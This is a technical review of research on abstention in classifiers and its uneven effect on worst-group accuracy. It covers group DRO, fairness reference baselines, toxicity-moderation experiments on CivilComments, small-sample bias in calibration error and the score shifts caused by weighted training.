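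Monte Carlo dropout gave curves similar to those from the softmax score. Worst-group accuracy tended to fall on CelebA, failed to rise consistently on the three mixed datasets, and rose slowly on MultiNLI. Dropout did slightly worse overall, with a larger drop on Waterbirds and smaller gains on CheXpert-device. The failure therefore occurs with both scores, but they come from the same trained network, so a shortcut in that network can distort both.

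### Two references for a fair comparison

Even when worst-group accuracy rises, it may rise less than expected. The worst group has the highest error rate, so a rule that detected errors equally well in every group would tend to raise that group's accuracy faster than average accuracy. Jones and colleagues used this expectation to define a benchmark, the group-agnostic reference.

At each threshold, the reference keeps as many correct and as many wrong predictions as the real classifier, but draws them at random from all the correct and all the wrong predictions at full coverage. Let $C(\tau)$ be the share of inputs that the classifier answers correctly at threshold $\tau$, and $I(\tau)$ the share it answers wrongly. With a subscript $g$, the same symbols refer to inputs in group $g$. The reference then has an expected accuracy on that group of

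$$\tilde A_g(\tau) = \frac{C_g(0)\,\dfrac{C(\tau)}{C(0)}}{C_g(0)\,\dfrac{C(\tau)}{C(0)} + I_g(0)\,\dfrac{I(\tau)}{I(0)}}$$

Every group keeps the same fraction of its correct predictions and the same fraction of its errors. This is equalized odds, a criterion from the fairness literature, applied to the decision to answer. Coverage can still differ between groups, because a group with more errors gets more abstentions.

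The Robin Hood reference favors the worst group more. It also keeps the classifier's totals of correct and wrong predictions, but distributes them to make group accuracies as equal as possible. Finding the best subset would take too long, so Jones and colleagues approximate it step by step. Whenever the classifier abstains on an error, they remove an error from the group with the lowest accuracy at that point, and whenever it abstains on a correct prediction, they remove a correct prediction from the group with the highest accuracy.

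Suppose a test set has 1,000 inputs, of which 100 belong to the worst group. At full coverage, the model is right on 60 of those 100 and on 860 of the other 900. At some threshold, it keeps 690 of its 920 correct predictions (75%) and 20 of its 80 errors (25%). The table shows one possible result for the classifier and the corresponding references.

| | Worst group: correct / wrong | Worst-group accuracy | Others: correct / wrong | Others' accuracy |
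|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full coverage | 60 / 40 | 60% | 860 / 40 | 96% |
| Classifier | 30 / 15 | 67% | 660 / 5 | 99% |
| Group-agnostic reference | 45 / 10 | 82% | 645 / 10 | 98% |
| Robin Hood reference | 60 / 2 | 97% | 630 / 18 | 97% |

The last three rows have the same overall accuracy and coverage, so they would look identical on an average curve. Abstention raised the classifier's worst-group accuracy by 7 points, but a group-agnostic rule would have raised it by 22.

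The two references can be used for evaluation but not deployment, because both need the true labels and the Robin Hood version also needs the group labels. A confidence score that favors the worst group should produce a curve between them. Under ERM, softmax response fell well short of even the group-agnostic reference on the worst group, and Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results.

### Why the worst group tends to fall behind

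Proposition 3 of the study gives a necessary condition for the worst group to match or beat the group-agnostic reference at every threshold. It applies when the worst group's accuracy is above 50% and the combined accuracy of the other groups is higher still, but below 100%. Let $f_w(0)$ and $f_o(0)$ be the densities of the two margin distributions at zero, with $f_w(0)$ positive, and let $A_w$ and $A_o$ be the accuracies at full coverage. Then the condition is

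$$\frac{f_o(0)}{f_w(0)} \le \frac{1-A_o}{1-A_w}$$

If the worst group has 70% accuracy and the others have 95%, the right side is $0.05/0.30$, or one sixth. The other groups' density at zero may therefore be at most one sixth of the worst group's.

This is because a very small threshold removes errors from each group in proportion to that group's density at zero, whereas the reference removes the same fraction of errors from every group. The worst group has six times as many errors per input, so it needs six times the density at zero to lose the same fraction of them.

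Even a model that meets this condition can fall behind, because a small threshold also removes correct predictions. Counting both effects means comparing how fast the odds of an error fall. Let $F_w$ be the worst group's error rate at full coverage, $F$ the overall error rate, and $f(0)$ the density of all margins at zero. To keep up with the reference initially, the worst group needs

$$f_w(0)\left(\frac{1}{F_w}-\frac{1}{1-F_w}\right) \;\ge\; f(0)\left(\frac{1}{F}-\frac{1}{1-F}\right)$$

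With the same accuracies and a worst group that makes up a tenth of the inputs, $F$ is 0.075. The inequality then limits the other groups' density to about one sixteenth of the worst group's, compared with one sixth in Proposition 3. If the worst group makes up a quarter of the inputs, abstention immediately does worse than the reference, even if no other group has margins near zero.

Proposition 4 covers a simpler case in which the worst group trails the reference at every threshold. It assumes that one margin distribution is a shifted copy of the other and that their density is log-concave, meaning its logarithm is concave, as for a Gaussian. The proof also assumes that the distributions are symmetric. Under these assumptions, raising the threshold increases the worst group's share of the surviving errors and decreases its share of the surviving correct predictions. Both shares stay fixed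 in the reference, so the worst group can never overtake it.

Gaussian margins with unit variance illustrate how far behind the worst group can fall. If its accuracy is 70% and the other groups' accuracy is 95%, the mean margins are 0.52 and 1.64. The other groups' density at zero is then 0.30 times the worst group's, nearly twice the limit in Proposition 3. The following figures assume that the worst group makes up a tenth of the inputs.

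| Threshold τ | Overall coverage | Worst-group coverage | Worst-group accuracy | Group-agnostic reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 66% | 77% | 84% |
| 1 | 71% | 38% | 83% | 93% |
| 2 | 33% | 8% | 92% | 99% |

Abstention helps the worst group throughout this example, as Proposition 1 implies for a group with more than 50% accuracy. The group is still up to 10 points below the reference, and it loses coverage much faster than the other groups.

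CheXpert-device comes close to this case. Under ERM, the distributions of its worst-group and average margins were roughly shifted copies of each other, and the worst group fell significantly below the reference at all thresholds. Waterbirds fits a related result, Corollary 1, which allows one distribution to be stretched as well as shifted relative to the other. Under the accuracy assumptions of Proposition 3 and with log-concave margins, the worst group can match the reference at all thresholds only if its margins are less spread out than those of the other groups, but on Waterbirds they were more spread out.

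A less accurate group can beat the reference, but simulations by Jones and colleagues suggest this is rare. They fixed one group's margin distribution as a Gaussian with mean and variance 1 and varied the mean and variance of an equally large, less accurate group. The less accurate group did worse than the reference under most settings. It did better mainly when its variance was small and the condition of Proposition 3 held.

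### The same test after group DRO

These results suggest that training could help by bringing group accuracies closer together, which makes the condition in Proposition 3 easier to meet. For example, with accuracies of 88% and 90%, the other groups' density at zero may be up to five sixths of the worst group's. If all groups had identical margin distributions, the classifier would match the group-agnostic reference exactly at every threshold.

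Group DRO narrowed the accuracy gaps at full coverage. Worst-group accuracy rose as coverage fell on all five datasets, including CelebA, where abstention had harmed the worst group under ERM. It rose about as fast as in the group-agnostic reference, though small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. Matching the reference is a modest standard of success, since the reference treats groups alike and does not favor the weakest.

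The margin distributions explain the improvement. Under ERM, the worst groups' margins lay further to the left and included disproportionately many confident errors. After group DRO, the worst-group and average distributions looked much more alike. Group DRO minimizes the highest group loss and does not compare the shapes of distributions, so this similarity is an empirical finding about these five trained models.

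On the three image datasets, Jones and colleagues used much lower learning rates and much stronger weight decay (a penalty on large parameter values) for group DRO than for standard training. These differences also matter for interpreting the comparison between the two methods.

| Dataset | Learning rate: ERM | Learning rate: group DRO | Weight decay: ERM | Weight decay: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
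| CelebA | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| Waterbirds | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| CheXpert-device | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.1 |
| CivilComments | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| MultiNLI | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 0 | 0 |

On Waterbirds, group DRO used weight decay 10,000 times stronger and a learning rate 100 times lower than ERM. These settings were reasonable, since Sagawa and colleagues had found that group DRO needs strong regularization. But regularization also limits how confident a network becomes. Without ERM runs under the same settings, the image experiments cannot separate the objective's effect on the margins from that of regularization. In earlier CelebA runs by Sagawa and colleagues, heavy regularization did not help ERM's worst group. Regularization alone is therefore unlikely to explain the accuracy gains, though those runs provide no evidence about the confidence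 ranking.

On two datasets, CivilComments and CheXpert-device, the ERM and group DRO checkpoints (saved versions of the model) came from different points in training. Jones and colleagues trained for three passes through the data. They kept the ERM model with the highest average accuracy, which came after the second pass, and the group DRO model with the highest worst-group accuracy, which came after the first. An extra pass can make a network more confident, so it could explain part of the difference in margins.

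MultiNLI provides the cleanest comparison because both models used the same learning rate, weight decay and batch size, and both performed best after the third pass through the training data. They differed only in the group DRO objective, which included an adjustment for group size with its constant set to 1. The MultiNLI result is therefore the study's best evidence that the robust objective itself can make abstention work more evenly across groups. The group DRO models for CelebA and Waterbirds used the same group-size adjustment.

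### Exceptions, and how far label noise explains them

The study's abstract describes the improvement as uniform across groups, but the appendix reports exceptions on the two text datasets. On MultiNLI, accuracy dropped in two groups at about 20% average coverage. On CivilComments, two groups improved only slowly.

The MultiNLI drops affect very few predictions. They occur where the model answers less than 1% of the inputs in those two groups, so a handful of errors could change the accuracy a lot. Jones and colleagues also read the 20 examples from the two groups on which the model was most confident and judged that 17 had the wrong label. A correct answer to a mislabelled example counts as an error, and a high threshold does not remove it if the model is confident. This is persuasive evidence about the extreme end of the curve, but it does not establish the rate of label errors in the rest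 of MultiNLI, since 20 examples chosen for extreme confidence are not a random sample.

For CivilComments, they removed comments on which 50% to 60% of the annotations were toxic, and the remaining data gave curves closer to those on the other datasets. Disagreement among annotators is a plausible cause of the slow improvement, but with a label cut-off at 50%, this filter removes contentious comments only from the toxic class. Comments with 40% to 50% toxic annotations are about as contentious but stay in the data as non-toxic. The filter may therefore improve the curves partly by making the toxic class easier.

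### What the remedy requires and leaves out

Group DRO requires group labels in training, which can be costly to obtain, and knowing in advance which groups matter. Alloula and colleagues found that poorly chosen groups can prevent gains in worst-group accuracy.

Other methods need fewer group labels. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) builds on a technique that trains a network normally, then retrains only its last layer on a smaller, group-balanced set. The idea is that standard training already produces useful features but gives the misleading ones too much weight in the last layer. *Just Train Twice* (2021) trains one model briefly, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. It needs no group labels in training, but it still needs a validation set that either has them or represents the expected change in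 the data. Both methods aim to improve worst-group accuracy at full coverage, which doesn't settle how they affect the ranking of examples by confidence.

Equal accuracy does not guarantee similar margins either. Abstention helps a group whose errors have the lowest confidence and harms one whose errors have the highest. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation depends on the margins as well as accuracy. A later toxicity experiment, in which abstention failed after group DRO, suggests that this matters in practice.

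The study also does not account for the harm that uneven abstention could cause, although it plots coverage for each group. If a hospital sends every deferred case to a doctor who has time, a group with low coverage may even get better care. But the group is worse off if deferral means a long wait, however accurate the remaining predictions are.

*The Margin Knows the Background*, by Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), measures the imbalance on Waterbirds. With a threshold set for 80% coverage, the least-covered group's coverage was 13 to 22 points below the overall figure in three models. Using the largest raw class score as the confidence score instead cut that gap to between 4 and 6 points but raised overall error by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On NICO++, a set of photographs of 60 object categories in six contexts, the same change raised error in the worst context by 5.4 to 6.6 points. More equal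 coverage can therefore come with lower accuracy, including for the group with the most errors.

### Later tests

Searches of work from 2025 and 2026 found no repeat of the group DRO experiments, whether with large language models or with robust methods that need no group labels. The main positive finding still rests on the original five datasets and networks that are small by current standards.

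Sahoo and colleagues ran an experiment closely related to the standard-training half of this comparison. They tested two versions of CLIP and one of SigLIP, vision-language models that classify an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the possible classes. They used the pretrained models without further training, so the experiment has no bearing on group DRO. One set of descriptions used the names of the two classes, such as "a photo of a waterbird." For a second set, they named 200 bird species and pooled the species' scores into the two classes, which gave more accurate predictions. The confidence score was the gap between the two class scores, which, with only two classes, ranks inputs in the same order as softmax response.

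The table shows Waterbirds error rates at two coverage targets. Worst-group error here means the highest error rate in any group at that threshold.

| Model | Descriptions | Worst-group error, 90% target | Worst-group error, 70% target | Overall error, 90% target | Overall error, 70% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | Class names | 57.2% | 60.8% | 27.9% | 24.6% |
| LAION CLIP | Class names | 73.0% | 78.6% | 37.2% | 34.7% |
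| SigLIP | Class names | 51.2% | 52.7% | 14.6% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI CLIP | Species names | 30.6% | 24.0% | 12.6% | 6.9% |
| LAION CLIP | Species names | 30.0% | 21.4% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| SigLIP | Species names | 6.7% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 0.7% |

With class names, worst-group error rose as the models abstained more, while overall error fell. With species names, both fell. This matches the 50% threshold in Proposition 1, since worst-group error rose where the models got more than half of the worst group's answers wrong and fell where they got most of them right. The increase for SigLIP is small, but the two CLIP models clearly show the CelebA pattern in a newer kind of classifier.

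Sahoo and colleagues also reused the group-agnostic reference. At the 80% target, worst-group error on Waterbirds was clearly above the reference in five of the six combinations of model and descriptions. For OpenAI CLIP with species names, the error was 28.1% and the reference was 22.7%. On NICO++, no model's error in its worst context was clearly above the reference, so the shortfall that Jones and colleagues found on all five of their datasets is not universal. Jones and colleagues chose datasets with known shortcuts, whereas the NICO++ groups are contexts in which all the categories appear.

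An experiment with edited images supports the role of the shortcut on Waterbirds. Sahoo and colleagues kept each bird fixed and replaced its background with one of the other type or another of the same type. With species names, switching to the other type moved the margin 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as replacing the background with another of the same type. Confidence in these models thus partly reflects whether the bird matches its surroundings. The composite images may contain artifacts, and SigLIP's ratio of 1.39 fell below the criterion of 1.5 that the other two models met.

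Delzer and Bender provide indirect evidence about how group DRO affects confidence. On one version of a toy dataset of squares, the model with standard training misclassified nearly all minority examples, and group DRO corrected about half of them. Group DRO also lowered confidence scores and reduced accuracy on the majority groups. In another version, majority accuracy stayed high, but confidence still fell. Confidence can fall without changing how the predictions are ranked, so these results do not show whether abstention improves.

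For language models, the closest work adjusts abstention after training, whereas group DRO tries to change the model itself. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) uses held-out data to keep each group's error among answered questions within a budget, set at 10% in its experiments on two question-answering benchmarks. Under the same budget, a group with a persistently high error rate gets fewer answers, so coverage is not equal across groups.

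## Toxicity detection, where abstention failed after group DRO

Content moderation suits abstention because platforms already employ people who can judge the comments a classifier leaves undecided. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, compared ways of choosing which comments those people review. Sending them the comments the model was least certain about consistently worked better than the widely used strategy of choosing by toxicity score.

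Abstention only works if the trained model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Jones and colleagues found that abstention raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments after group DRO. But in a single-author preprint from May 2026, Surana used comments from the same source and found that, after group DRO, the overall error rate rose as the model abstained on more comments.

### Three training methods and three corrections

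Surana used 200,000 CivilComments examples and DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT. Each group combines the label, toxic or not, with the first identity that matches the comment, such as female, male, white, black or Jewish. Comments that mention no identity are classed as background. Jones and colleagues had used a single identity, Christianity, which gave them four fairly large groups. Surana's scheme covers more kinds of comment, but some of its groups are tiny.

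Surana's first-match rule assigns each comment to one group, whereas *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark collection that includes a version of CivilComments, marks eight identities separately, so a comment can belong to several groups. One of Surana's examples is a sentence comparing how often the police shoot white and black people. Under the first-match rule, it can count towards only one of those two identities in both training and testing.

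Surana trained one model with ERM, one with extra weight on individual examples, and one with group DRO. The group DRO step size $\eta$, which controls how fast the group weights change, was 0.001. Surana then tried three corrections on each model: temperature scaling, abstention below a confidence threshold, and a separate cut-off for each identity for calling a comment toxic, instead of the usual 0.5.

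Surana measures ranking by AUC (also called AUROC), the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random non-toxic one. BPSN AUC, short for "background positive, subgroup negative," is the same probability when the toxic comment mentions no identity and the non-toxic one mentions a particular identity. A low value means the model often scores harmless comments about a group, such as white people, above toxic comments that mention no identity.

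| | ERM | Reweighted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall AUC | 0.940 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| Overall ECE | 0.013 | 0.042 | 0.134 |
| Risk as coverage falls | falls steeply | falls less steeply | rises |

Both alternatives to ERM partly achieved their aim. Reweighting raised BPSN AUC by 0.06 to 0.12, depending on the identity, and group DRO ranked second on that measure. Overall AUC fell by little more than a point.

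Calibration worsened much more. ERM already had a higher ECE in every identity group, by 0.029 to 0.134, although its overall ECE was close to zero. Reweighting widened the gap by up to 0.232. Surana reports that group DRO removed the gap, but only because calibration was now poor everywhere. Group DRO's overall ECE was 0.134. The preprint's abstract gives the overall figure as 0.118, which is the value for comments that mention no identity.

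An ECE of 0.118 on the background and 0.134 on the whole test set is hard to reconcile with the claim that the gap disappeared. When all groups use the same bins, the overall ECE can't exceed the size-weighted average of the groups' ECEs, because pooling can only cancel overconfidence in one group against underconfidence in another. The remaining comments must therefore average more than 0.134. If they made up a fifth of the test set, they would have to average at least 0.198, which is 0.08 above the background. Unless the two figures come from different samples or different bins, some disparity remained after group DRO.

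Temperature scaling had no effect because the best temperature for all three models was 1.0, which leaves the scores unchanged. The ERM model had little miscalibration to correct. For the other two, Surana attributes the result to miscalibration that varied, since a single temperature can only push all scores away from 0.5 or pull them all towards it. With only two classes, even a better temperature would not have changed the risk-coverage curves.

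### Abstention under each method

Abstention worked very well with ERM, reducing risk from 5.35% at full coverage to 0.75% at 70% coverage. Out of 10,000 comments, the model would get 535 wrong. If the 3,000 comments it was least confident about were deferred to moderators, about 53 errors would remain among the other 7,000. The moderators would receive the other 480 or so errors, which is 16% of the deferred comments.

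After reweighting, risk still fell as coverage decreased, but less steeply. After group DRO it rose, so moderators would spend their time on the cases that least needed review. Surana shows this rise in a figure without tabulating it, so its direction is clear, but its size and the coverage at which it starts are not.

The reweighted and group DRO models have almost the same AUC, but their curves go in opposite directions. AUC depends on the order of the toxicity scores, which range from 0 to 1, while abstention depends on how far each score is from 0.5. Comparing the two models by AUC would therefore not reveal that abstention fails for the group DRO model.

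### An unequal benefit under ERM

ERM's good average curve also hides a large difference between groups. Surana tracked the error gap, which is a group's error rate minus the background error rate. The gap for comments that mention white identity fell only from +0.199 at full coverage to +0.114 at 70% coverage, while the gap for comments that mention women or men nearly vanished.

If background comments have about the average error rate, a rough calculation gives the model an error rate on comments in the white group of about 25% at full coverage and about 12% at 70% coverage. Abstention therefore halves the group's error, while it cuts overall error to a seventh.

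A stricter comparison is the group-agnostic reference of Jones and colleagues, which removes the same fraction of errors from every group. At 70% coverage, ERM keeps about 10% of its errors and 73% of its correct answers. In a group with 25% error, those fractions would leave an error rate of about 4%, a third of the estimated 12%. The estimate assumes that 70% is the coverage of the whole test set, but the gap is large enough that a fair amount of imprecision would not eliminate it. The gap is also consistent with what Jones and colleagues found under ERM on all five of their datasets.

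Surana attributes the white group's result to confident errors, which a confidence filter can't remove. The preprint lists five harmless comments from this group that the ERM model scored as toxic. The table gives a paraphrase of each comment and each model's toxicity score for it.

| Harmless comment | ERM | Reweighted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condemns the Nazis in Charlottesville | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
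| Wishes racist "trash" back on the person who talks it | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Describes a man's skin as white | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Compares police shootings of white and black people | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Points out the irony of somebody being an old white man | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.14 |

The examples don't support the explanation well for ERM. ERM is calibrated well enough overall to estimate the threshold. The deferred 30% of comments have an error rate of 16%, so their average confidence should be near 0.84, and the threshold must be higher than that. The comments at 0.65 and 0.68 would go to a moderator, and the one at 0.81 probably would too. Confident errors may still account for the gap of +0.114, but most of them would have to be errors other than these.

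The problem is far clearer in the other two models. At a threshold of 0.85, the model trained with reweighting classifies all five comments and gets them all wrong. The group DRO model also classifies all five and gets only the last one right.

However, Surana picked the examples from ERM's own errors with a score above 0.6. The list therefore can't include harmless comments that only the other models misjudge, and it doesn't show how many of ERM's errors those models correct.

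### Errors above 0.99, and why separate cut-offs did not help

Surana also counted harmless identity comments with a toxicity score above 0.99. ERM had none. The shares ranged from 1.5% to 4.3% after reweighting and group DRO, with the highest group DRO share at 3.3%. In a group with 100 harmless comments, these shares amount to between one and four comments, and finding none in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The absence of such comments across all groups under ERM is therefore stronger evidence than the figure for any single group.

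Choosing a separate cut-off for each identity is a common way to correct a model that scores one group too high. If a group's harmless comments cluster around 0.6, raising its cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 clears most of them and misses few additional toxic comments. Raising the cut-off cannot fix errors near the top of the range without missing many more. Suppose a group has 100 harmless and 20 toxic comments, with four of the harmless ones scoring above 0.99 and half of the toxic ones scoring below it. Any cut-off high enough to clear those four comments would let at least ten toxic comments through. Surana found that per-identity cut-offs could not fix this kind of error after either training method.

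Abstention has the same difficulty, because a threshold that catches an error at 0.995 confidence also defers nearly everything else. Separate cut-offs for each group also have a practical drawback, because the system must identify which identity each new comment mentions and learn each cut-off from that group's own examples, and the rarest identities have very few.

Confidence may also be the wrong way to choose which comments a human should read. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026), a preprint on content moderation that draws on the CivilComments raters, reports that a model can be confident about comments on which people disagree. Satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language may be examples. The preprint recommends testing any escalation signal against annotator disagreement before relying on it, but cautions that disagreement in this data reflects one particular pool of raters.

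That finding makes the count of confident errors harder to interpret. The label is the raters' majority verdict, so a confident prediction of "toxic" counts as an error even when nearly half of the raters agreed with it. The second example in the table, which answers an insult with an insult, could well be such a case.

### The argument that group DRO separates confidence from correctness

Surana argues that the curve rises because group DRO breaks the link between the model's confidence and its accuracy. The strongest version of this argument starts from ERM, which weights every training example equally, so a score near 1 reduces total loss only for wording that is almost always toxic in the data. One harmless comment scored 0.99 adds as much loss as hundreds of correct answers at that confidence save. Group DRO instead weights each example by its group's loss, regardless of how clear its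 wording is. An easy way to reduce a high loss on a group of toxic comments is to raise the score of everything that resembles them, including harmless comments with the same vocabulary. Each score then reflects the group's weight as well as the evidence in the comment. Abstention treats the whole score as confidence, so it keeps the comments whose scores were raised most and discards comments with moderate scores that the model often classified correctly.

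Several of the results are consistent with poor calibration explaining the failure. Group DRO multiplied ECE by ten while AUC fell by only 0.012, so the model still ranked comments well by toxicity, but its confidence was poorly calibrated. Across the three models, abstention also worked better when ECE was lower.

Smoothly spread scores produce an initial fall in risk as the model defers. If risk really rises from the first deferral instead, that also fits, and the model must then assign very few scores in the middle of the range.

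The argument is weakest where it relies on scores above 0.99. The reweighted model gave such scores to at least as many harmless identity comments as the group DRO model did, yet its curve fell. Those errors therefore can't be what made group DRO's curve rise. They are also too few, since they are a small percentage of comments that seem to be a minority of the test set. The overall curve would rise only if there were many confident errors among background comments or toxic ones, and Surana's counts cover neither.

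Poor calibration doesn't explain the failure, because a model with a high ECE can still assign its lowest confidence to its errors. The result shows that this model's confidence ranking failed, but the reason remains a hypothesis. Surana prefers reweighting to group DRO on this benchmark because it is better calibrated and compatible with abstention, but warns that both methods produce confident errors that ERM does not make on harmless identity comments.

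### How small groups inflate calibration error

The group comparisons rest on very few comments. The test set contains 83 comments that mention Jewish identity, 129 that mention gay or lesbian identity and 146 that mention Black identity, and Surana acknowledges that the confidence intervals for such groups are wide. With 83 comments and a true error rate of 10%, the 95% interval extends about 6.5 percentage points either way.

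ECE has a further problem, because in small samples it is too high on average as well as noisy. Suppose a bin contains $n_b$ predictions with confidence $c$, and the model is perfectly calibrated. Its accuracy in the bin still varies by chance, and ECE takes the absolute value of each deviation, so deviations in opposite directions add up instead of canceling. The expected gap in the bin is roughly

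$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,c\,(1-c)}{\pi\, n_b}}$$

This is about 0.10 for ten predictions at a confidence of 0.8, and 0.01 for a thousand. The next table applies the formula to a perfectly calibrated model whose scores are spread evenly over 15 equal-width bins, the binning Surana uses.

| Test comments | Expected ECE, true value zero |
|---|---|
| 83 | 0.13 |
| 129 | 0.11 |
| 146 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 |
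| 10,000 | 0.01 |

Toxicity scores cluster near zero, which makes the effect smaller. If 70% of the 83 scores lie around 0.03 and the rest are spread evenly, the expected ECE is about 0.08. That is still more than half of the largest gap Surana reports for ERM, so sampling noise alone could produce much of the apparent disparity in the smallest groups.

*Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) proves that measured ECE overestimates, on average, the true calibration error of the binned model. *V-ECE* (2026) traces this bias to using the same data to fit the bins and to measure the distance from them. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model with realistic confidence scores and 15 equal-width bins. With 200 examples, the measured error was systematically large.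 In another simulation, fewer than 500 examples could reliably reveal only a miscalibration above 10%, and detecting one of 2% took more than 10,000. They used a squared version of the measure, so their numbers apply only approximately to Surana's. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) also shows, for a squared version, that the bias shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%, so of two equally small groups, the one with more errors will tend to have its miscalibration overestimated more.

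This does the most harm in comparisons between groups. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, warn that standard measures give higher values in smaller groups even when calibration is equally good. In their study of repeat offending among young people in Catalonia, they excluded every group with fewer than 100 test cases and still found the uncertainty in small groups too great for reliable statements about fairness. That minimum would also have excluded Surana's smallest group.

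In *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis*, Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023) studied models that detect malignant skin lesions. The models seemed worse calibrated for dark-skinned patients, who were about twenty times rarer in the data than light-skinned ones. The differences disappeared when the researchers reduced the light-skinned group to the same size.

Ricci Lara and colleagues also found, in synthetic data, that sample size affects the measured calibration error less when a model is badly calibrated. Large true gaps between confidence and accuracy mostly keep their sign despite the noise, so taking absolute values adds little to the estimate. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) gives an example from an 8-billion-parameter language model tested on sentences about gender and occupation. The model was badly calibrated at both sample sizes, and its average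 ECE differed only modestly, at 0.263 in samples of 50 and 0.240 in samples of 500.

This bears on the claim that group DRO removed the calibration gap. A group of 83 comments can appear worse calibrated than a very large background even when the two are equally well calibrated. If scores are spread evenly over the bins, the small group appears worse by about 0.13 when both are perfectly calibrated, but by only about 0.05 when the model is overconfident by 0.118 in every bin for both. A gap measured under ERM could therefore shrink by more than half under group DRO without any change in how fairly the model treats the groups. Surana's confidence intervals do not correct this bias, because resampling the same 83 comments reproduces it and adds to it. Comparing groups at equal sample sizes, as Ricci Lara and colleagues did, would have tested for this bias.

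The rising curve is computed from the whole test set and doesn't involve ECE, so none of these objections weakens it.

### One run, one model family, and weights that stayed on the background

A bigger question is whether a second training run would produce the same curve. Surana's intervals come from resampling the test comments 1,000 times, so they show how much the results for these three models might change with other comments, but not how much the models would vary between training runs. The preprint reports no repeated runs with different random seeds.

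Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) give reason to worry about this in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*. They trained a small network 50 times on an income-prediction task and found that differences between groups varied widely from run to run, while overall performance barely changed. Most of the variation came from the order in which the network saw the data. When they fixed the order and changed only the starting weights, the variation dropped sharply. Results varied most for under-represented groups, and group results could change a lot even between consecutive passes through the data. Their network had a single hidden layer, but they also cite work that found significant variation in fairness across 25 BERT models pretrained from different seeds.

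Ganesh and colleagues suggest using the variation between passes within one run as a substitute for repeated training, since it takes less compute. A similar check would suit Surana's result. If the group DRO curve rose at several checkpoints, an unlucky final state would be a less likely explanation. The overall curve may be steadier than the group differences that Ganesh and colleagues measured, since it draws on far more comments, but nobody has tested that for this model.

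All of Surana's experiments use DistilBERT. Surana expects the pattern to come from the training objectives rather than the architecture, but says it needs replication on larger models. The ERM model transferred badly to HateXplain, another dataset of hateful and harmless posts. Its AUC there was 0.564, little better than chance, so HateXplain can't serve as a second test of abstention.

The last difficulty is that the model may not have fully received the training that the name "group DRO" implies. Surana reduced $\eta$ from 0.01 to 0.001 to stabilize the group weights, but 83% of the weight stayed on comments that mention no identity.

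Rare groups may have been missing from most of the batches. A group that makes up 0.1% of the training data appears in only about 3% of batches of 32, while background comments are in nearly every batch, and common implementations raise a group's weight only when the batch contains it. Surana suggests oversampling the rare identities, which would address this problem. The identity groups that the method was supposed to protect shared 17% of the weight. This figure does not show how the other 83% was split between toxic and harmless background comments, and that split could shift all of the model's scores.

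## How training weights change what an abstention threshold means

Weighted training changes a model's scores as well as its accuracy. A weighted model can give a score of 0.9 to a comment that is equally likely to be toxic or harmless, so an abstention threshold that suited an ordinary model may select the wrong predictions to keep. If the model fits its weighted loss perfectly, we can derive the exact size of the change.

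### The odds shift

Take an input whose true chance of being positive is $r$. Suppose training multiplies the log loss by $w_1$ on positive examples and by $w_0$ on negative ones. If the model gives this input the score $s$, its expected loss is

$$-w_1\, r \ln s \;-\; w_0\,(1-r)\ln(1-s)$$

The loss is lowest where its derivative is zero, which means $w_1 r/s = w_0(1-r)/(1-s)$. Rearranging gives

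$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{w_1}{w_0}\cdot\frac{r}{1-r}$$

The score's odds are the true odds times the weight ratio $w_1/w_0$, so the weights add the constant $\ln(w_1/w_0)$ to every score on the log-odds scale. In *Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers*, Goto (2026) credits this identity to Elkan.

Adding a constant to the log-odds preserves the ranking from least to most toxic, so AUC stays the same. But confidence is the distance from log-odds of zero, and the constant shifts every input relative to that point. With weights of 9 to 1, confidence is lowest for inputs with a 10% chance of being positive, instead of 50% as in an ordinary model, and the model predicts "positive" for every input above 10%.

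A hypothetical set of 1,000 comments shows how this affects abstention, with all figures calculated from the formula rather than measured. In the set, 800 comments each have a 5% chance of being toxic and 200 each have a 30% chance, so about 100 are toxic and 900 are harmless. The usual inverse-frequency weighting therefore gives each toxic comment about nine times the weight of a harmless one.

| | Unweighted | Weighted 9 to 1 |
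|---|---|---|
| Score of the 800 comments | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Score of the 200 comments | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| Errors at full coverage | 40 + 60 | 40 + 140 |
| Risk at full coverage | 10% | 18% |
| Less confident comments | the 200 | the 800 |
| Risk after deferring them | 5% | 70% |
| AUC | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The unweighted model labels every comment harmless and defers the ones it is most likely to have misjudged. The weighted model flags 200 comments as harmful, 140 of them wrongly, and is more confident about those flags than about the 800 comments it labels harmless. Deferring the comments it is less confident about therefore removes most of its correct answers.

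The weighted model is still better by the standard it was trained for. It catches 60 of the 100 toxic comments, while the unweighted model catches none. Its balanced error, the average of the error rates on toxic and harmless comments, is 28%, compared with 50% for the unweighted model.

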